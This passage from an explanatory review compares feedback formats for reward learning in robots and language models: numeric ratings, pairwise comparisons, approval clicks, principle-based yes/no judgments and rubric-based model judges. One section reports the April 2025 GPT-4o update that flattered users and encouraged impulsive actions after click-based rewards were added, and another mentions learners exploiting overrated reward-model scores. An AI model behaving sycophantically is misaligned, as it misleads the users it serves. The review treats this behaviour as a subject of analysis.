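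People gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. They described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two formats equally. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an answer probably took about as long in either format. Watching two video clips takes longer than looking at two circles, and the cheetah clips were often nearly identical.

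This study used only two rating classes, so it compared good-or-bad labels with pairwise comparisons and didn't test whether people can use a finer scale. It did show that judging one clip at a time can be quicker and more pleasant than comparing two, which weakens the usual assumption that relative judgments are easier.

### R4: learning only the order of the classes

White and colleagues' loss pulls every clip in a class toward the middle of that class, even if some of the "good" clips are much better than others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces a method called R4 that avoids this by using only the order of the classes.

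At each training step, R4 picks one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted total reward. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. Suppose a teacher has rated three clips 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts totals of 4, 3 and 7. The model's ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is

[(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²] / 3 = 0.67

The loss would be zero whether the totals were 3, 4 and 7 or 3, 4 and 700. In practice, R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks. True ranks change in sudden jumps, so the training algorithm can't use them to work out which way to adjust the model.

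Kharyal and colleagues prove that the loss is "complete" and "minimal". Completeness means that every reward function that puts all higher-rated clips above all lower-rated ones reaches the lowest possible loss. Minimality means that no other reward function does. The teacher's true reward function is therefore always among the solutions, while White and colleagues' loss can exclude it.

The proof assumes that the teacher never puts a clip in the wrong class and that the model is flexible enough to represent the teacher's reward function. A further analysis shows that when ratings are inconsistent, R4 is trained toward each clip's average rating. It can still recover the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average. But the guarantee doesn't identify a single reward function, since many can order the rated clips the same way and differ in everything else.

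In tests with simulated ratings on six robot tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than White and colleagues' method and three comparison-based methods on three tasks, and reached significantly higher final returns on four. One walking task favoured ratings because the simulated teacher began with 16 rating classes and never made a mistake, so each rating could carry up to four bits of information. A comparison carries at most one bit, and people judging tones or tastes convey only about two bits per judgement.

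### Eight people choose their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues then tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could use as many rating classes as they liked, add a new one below the lowest if they saw something worse, and skip clips they were unsure about.

The raters each chose to use 4 to 12 classes and filled them unevenly, sometimes putting a single clip in a class. They also often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards from the task itself. R4 doesn't need the classes to be equal in size or evenly spaced, and it did much better than White and colleagues' method with the same ratings. R4's average final return was −28 for the arm and 1,410 for the hopping robot, compared with −45 and 724 for the other method.

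People rated their workload at 2.05 out of 7 on average. The first three participants didn't fill in this questionnaire, so the average covers at most five of the eight, and nobody tried giving comparisons instead of ratings, which would have provided a baseline. Most participants worked in computing, and the researchers had told everyone which kinds of behaviour were better and worse. That advice may have made the ratings steadier than they would be for a task where teachers have to form their own standards.

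### Scoring whole attempts

Another approach is to turn scores into comparisons and trust each comparison according to the gap between its two scores. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask teachers to score complete attempts at a task from 0 to 10. A complete attempt shows the outcome, which a two-second clip may not.

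When two attempts have different scores, the program trains the reward model as if the higher-scoring one were better with probability

1 − ½ / (gap + 2)²

A gap of 5 points gives a probability of 99%, and a gap of 1 point gives 94%. Liu and colleagues intended the probability to approach 50% for similar scores, but with their settings it never falls below 87.5%. That minimum is too high for teachers like those in Yu and colleagues' study, where more than a fifth of repeated scores differed by over two points.

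The main tests used a simulated teacher. With error-free scores, the method matched or beat PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. But each score covered 300 steps of behaviour, while each comparison covered two 50-step clips, so the teacher judged a similar amount of footage for both methods.

The researchers then added random errors to the scores. Adjusting for the gap helped on both tasks when the errors were small, but on only one when they were larger. Even the larger errors were modest compared with those people make, since they would cause only about 8% of repeated scores to differ by more than two points.

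Liu and colleagues also tried the method with a few real people, two according to one passage of the paper and four according to another. About 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. Alongside each new attempt, the screen showed four that the person had already scored, two with similar predicted rewards and two with similar movements, and people could revise the old scores. This probably made scoring more consistent by turning it partly into comparison. If Stewart, Brown and Chater are right that people judge each item against the previous one, it makes sense to choose useful reference points for them.

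Ji and Chen, who convert ratings into comparisons only within five-second windows, handle small gaps more cautiously by treating two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. To combine teachers, their program trains a reward model for each person and has the models vote on which of two clips is better. A lenient teacher and a strict one have equal influence because the program counts votes instead of averaging scores. With real ratings from 50 people, this voting version did better than learning directly from the numbers, and also beat a detailed reward function written by experts.

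### Six types of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest test of feedback formats, using ten simulated tasks. They trained reward models on ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a type of situation, and comparisons between such descriptions. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and the two formats based on descriptions generally did best.

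All of this feedback was simulated. The program calculated each clip's true reward, divided the range of rewards into ten equal bands and used the clip's band as its rating. These ratings therefore had equal steps, a fixed standard and the same meaning for everyone, which people's ratings seem to lack. The researchers also tested feedback with random noise, which hurt learning from ratings and comparisons more than learning from descriptions, but they didn't simulate drift or differences between teachers.

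The results therefore show that a reward model can learn well from a ten-point scale, but they don't show that people can use such a scale well. Using ten bands also avoids a problem in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 robot tasks, where totals varied so widely that exact scores were hard to learn from.

### How far this answers the case against numbers

With STEADY's processing, numeric feedback worked better than a simpler format, which suggests that it isn't inherently inferior, though this was only on one easy task. R4's results with real people show that the same ratings can produce a good learner or a poor one, depending on the loss function. When a learner does badly with numeric feedback, the problem may therefore be the program rather than the teacher.

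None of these studies had ordinary people teach the same task with both a fine scale and comparisons, so it is still unclear whether carefully processed ratings on a ten-point scale would work better than comparisons that take the teacher the same amount of time.

These methods also assume that a high score means the behaviour was good. If a teacher gives a 9 as a hint about what to do next, STEADY treats it as strong praise for the last action. If a teacher lowers the score for a step from 8 to 3 because the learner has improved, R4 fits a score in between, as if the change were a mistake.

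Learning how clips rank also does not prevent a learner from looping endlessly. When all the clips are the same length, R4, like comparisons, leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary, so a learner may still earn more by never reaching the goal.

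## Ratings, approval clicks and comparisons in training language models

A chatbot usually can't collect extra reward by prolonging a task, because most training methods treat a whole answer as a single action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual simplification, in which the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and each prompt is treated separately. Under this simplification, the reward model's arbitrary zero point does no harm. It can even differ between prompts, because the learner doesn't choose its prompts.

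Written answers also remove the timing problem. The teacher, often a paid annotator, reads a finished answer before judging it, so the judgment clearly applies to that answer. Annotators who judge stored answers also don't watch the learner improve, so they have less reason to encourage it or raise their standards.

Other difficulties grow with language models. An answer can run to several paragraphs and be accurate, badly organized and slightly rude at once. Many annotators share the work, and they may not agree on what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

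Annotators also never see most of what the learner writes, because a reward model scores it in their place. The learner tries to maximize

average reward − τ × KL(learner, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the learner's answers differ from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without this penalty, the learner may drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

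### The same answers, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. The table shows how these choices matched the direct comparisons on 500 pairs.

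| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given the same numbers of wins and ties. But most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

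Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side chose "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may pool different numbers of annotators, but it suggests that changing the format may affect judgments little more than changing the annotator does.

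The formats can still draw attention to different qualities. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the dense answer down, partly because it didn't follow the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with density raising ratings and accuracy deciding comparisons, so it would be rash to predict which quality will matter more in each format.

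The feedback format also affected how good the trained systems looked. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 5 and 4 points, respectively. A laboratory that both trains and tests with comparisons could therefore overestimate how much training on comparisons helped. However, the researchers trained both reward models on feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had too little from people.

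Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on both human ratings and comparisons. For most prompts, at least three annotators rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie.

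Here the formats agreed closely. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. The same people gave both judgments, one right after the other, so they probably still had their ratings in mind when they compared the responses. The researchers averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. Much of the dataset's consistency came from this filtering, which raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

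Comparing did add detail. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. To use the strength of a preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × log σ(r_better − r_worse)

They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with known right choices.

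| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings did about as well as comparisons that recorded how strongly one answer was preferred, and comparisons without that information did worst. The gaps are small and come from one benchmark, but they suggest that it helps to know how much better an answer is, whether that comes from ratings or comparisons.

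Ratings also produce scores that are easier to use. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings gives scores roughly within their range of 0 to 4, so a designer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The scores from the best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### Judging the same answer again

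Later studies have asked annotators to rate the same item more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had given the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. The user had typed "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. The researchers think some annotators have no opinion and give a number because the task requires one.

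That case is extreme. The same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. These scores were about as consistent as the repeated scores for robot clips in Yu and colleagues' study.

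Averaging may not remove these errors. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, though, because annotators who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

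People are also inconsistent when they compare answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified annotators contradicted themselves when comparing answers, especially on a harder set of questions.

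In the closest recent counterpart to Bansal and colleagues' experiment, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated and compared the same paintings. They agreed with one another more when comparing than when rating in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged. This supports using comparisons to get people to agree, but people can take in two paintings much faster than two long answers.

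### Asking how much better

Strength of preference matters for language models because one model has to answer every prompt. Correcting dangerous medical advice and improving the style of a biography each count as one win in a set of comparisons, but training may improve one at the expense of the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no method can always find the best model from such choices alone. Two people could choose the same answer on every prompt, and so produce identical data, but want different models because they disagree about which prompts matter most.

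In a test of the alternative, five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers and said how much they would pay to get the better one. This took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. In 401 small tests, annotators also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices.

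In full-scale training, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. The amounts helped on the pairs people cared about. With each pair weighted by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% for the method that used the amounts and 52.8% for the one that didn't. So people can give useful numbers, at least when the number measures the difference between two answers in front of them and the unit is familiar.

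### Learning from approval alone

Most people who use a chatbot see one answer at a time and may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, present a way to train on such judgments without pairs or a separate reward model. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. The method starts from how much more likely the learner is to give an answer than the starting model was:

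r = log [π(answer) / π_start(answer)]

It then applies one of two losses:

loss if approved = λ₁ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

loss if disapproved = λ₂ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Here z is a reference point, an estimate of the KL divergence between the learner and the starting model, and β controls how quickly the effect of a judgment levels off. With β at 0.1, λ₁ at 1 and z at 0, raising r from 0 to 10 for an approved answer cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.27. If the learner raises r by changing so broadly that z also rises to 10, the loss returns to 0.5, so the learner has to learn what sets approved answers apart.

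Because the sigmoid function σ flattens out at both ends, a click on an answer that the learner already strongly favours or avoids has little effect. This can protect the learner from mistaken clicks, but it may also prevent it from learning from difficult examples that it needs.

The two weights correct for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. When there is one approved answer for every ten disapproved, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting approvals 10 to 15 times as heavily as disapprovals. A designer could instead weight disapprovals more heavily to offset surplus praise, but this wouldn't reveal which answers didn't deserve the praise.

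The researchers compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs by raising r for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one maths test, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO still scored 50.0% with only one answer from each pair, half the data. An even simpler method, reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 and −1, matched DPO on six of the seven models, though it was harder to tune. So a crude number can work well as a reward when each answer is a single action.

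These results are better evidence about the learning method than about thumbs-up clicks, because nobody in the main experiments had approved or disapproved of answers individually. The researchers made the labels by splitting pairs, calling the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad, though both might be good or both bad. With one answer per prompt from another dataset, KTO's win rate was 63.1% and DPO's was 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the KTO loss to diffusion language models.

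### When clicks rewarded flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

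OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. More clicks, or more consistent ones, would not have solved this.

Asking for comparisons might not have helped either. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

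OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the flattery. The case is good evidence that an easily given signal can measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

### Yes or no on a stated principle

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the person liked. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) break the judgment into yes-or-no questions about stated principles, such as whether an answer is accurate or its code is readable. They argue that people use five-point scales differently, especially when rating narrow qualities. People agree more easily on whether an answer is concise than on whether it is concise or very concise.

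A language model answered these questions from written comments that more than 7,000 annotators had made on about 40,000 pairs of answers. It turned each comment into principles, marked each principle "yes", "no" or "partially", and quoted the passage that supported it. The researchers, at the chip company NVIDIA, removed the 13.8% of cases marked "partially" and kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the model's in 88.9% of cases.

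The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and the reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

The table compares versions of this method with a Bradley-Terry model on two benchmarks that mostly test whether a reward model can recognize the correct answer.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
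| Yes or no on many principles, tested with accuracy only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes or no on many principles, tested with the most relevant one | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Switching from comparisons to a yes-or-no question about general helpfulness gained only 1.4 and 2.5 points. The best results came from training the reward model on narrow principles and then specifying which one mattered for each type of question, an input the comparison-trained model did not have.

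Wang and colleagues then used the method to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. But this version of their reward model generated lengthy reasoning before answering and the Bradley-Terry model did not, so the gap can't be attributed to the format alone.

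### One comparison for each criterion

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, keep the comparison but split it into parts. A language model first identifies how two answers differ and writes a rubric for that pair, which is a list of criteria with weights. A general rulebook tells it which kinds of criteria to prioritize and which failures to treat as unacceptable. For each criterion, the model gives a verdict v from −2 to 2, and a program combines the verdicts using the weights w:

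overall preference = Σ(w × v) / Σw

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and tone a weight of 1. If the first answer is slightly more accurate (+1) but has a much worse tone (−2), the weighted average is (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25, so the first answer narrowly wins. A designer can see which criterion decided the result and change the rulebook without retraining the judge.

The program picks one of the eight answers to a prompt at random and compares the other seven with it, because comparing all 28 pairs would be slow. It uses automatic checks for requirements that don't need a comparison, such as a word limit or working code.

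Jia and colleagues report that their system did better than earlier reward models on four benchmarks and produced steady gains when it replaced an ordinary reward model in training. The method uses numbers throughout, but each verdict is about how two particular answers differ on one quality, so nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means for every possible answer.

### How much of the judging models do

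In the Open Rubric System, a language model makes all the subjective judgments during training. The researchers used about 2,000 human-labelled pairs to test and improve the general rulebook, and people can revise the rules for particular subjects. As early as 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid $750 for about 71,000 judgments generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo and collected only about 6,000 from people.

People do more in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where two to six annotators judge a pair of answers to each training prompt. A language model then compares new answers to that prompt, either with their judgments in its input or after training on the whole set of judgments. In each of these projects, people judge a sample and a model judges the answers that the learner produces in training. The projects don't show what share of the judging models now do across the industry.

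Model judges have trouble with rating scales too. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five models judged 403 pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer made better use of what the chatbot knew about the user. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each answer from 1 to 5, they gave the better one a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. They tied 35.9% of pairs and put only about 1% in the wrong order. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of scoring to 81%, so about two-thirds of the gap comes from the coarse scale.

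*MENLO* (2025), a study covering 47 languages, found that seeing two answers together can also improve scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that comparisons by model judges were more reliable than scores based on a general rubric, and that the design of the question mattered more than the number of judges.

Comparisons can also produce a winner when two answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. The judges still picked winners when comparing the answers, and often changed their choice when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features to an answer changed model judges' comparisons more often than their scores.

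### What laboratories use

Laboratories describe using a mixture of feedback formats. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its rewards take several things into account, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published guidelines and whether users like an answer. Later that year, NVIDIA's researchers wrote that recent general-purpose open-weight models were learning from both human feedback and automatic checks of correctness. The Open Rubric System, from an Alibaba team working on applications of the company's Qwen models, combines comparisons made by a model with automatic checks. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey still presents a reward model trained on human comparisons as the standard method.

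These documents don't establish which format matters most in the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI's account is more than a year old, and Alibaba's paper describes a method, not the full training process for a released model. A laboratory can also use several formats at once, and the GPT-4o case shows that how it weights them can matter as much as which ones it uses.
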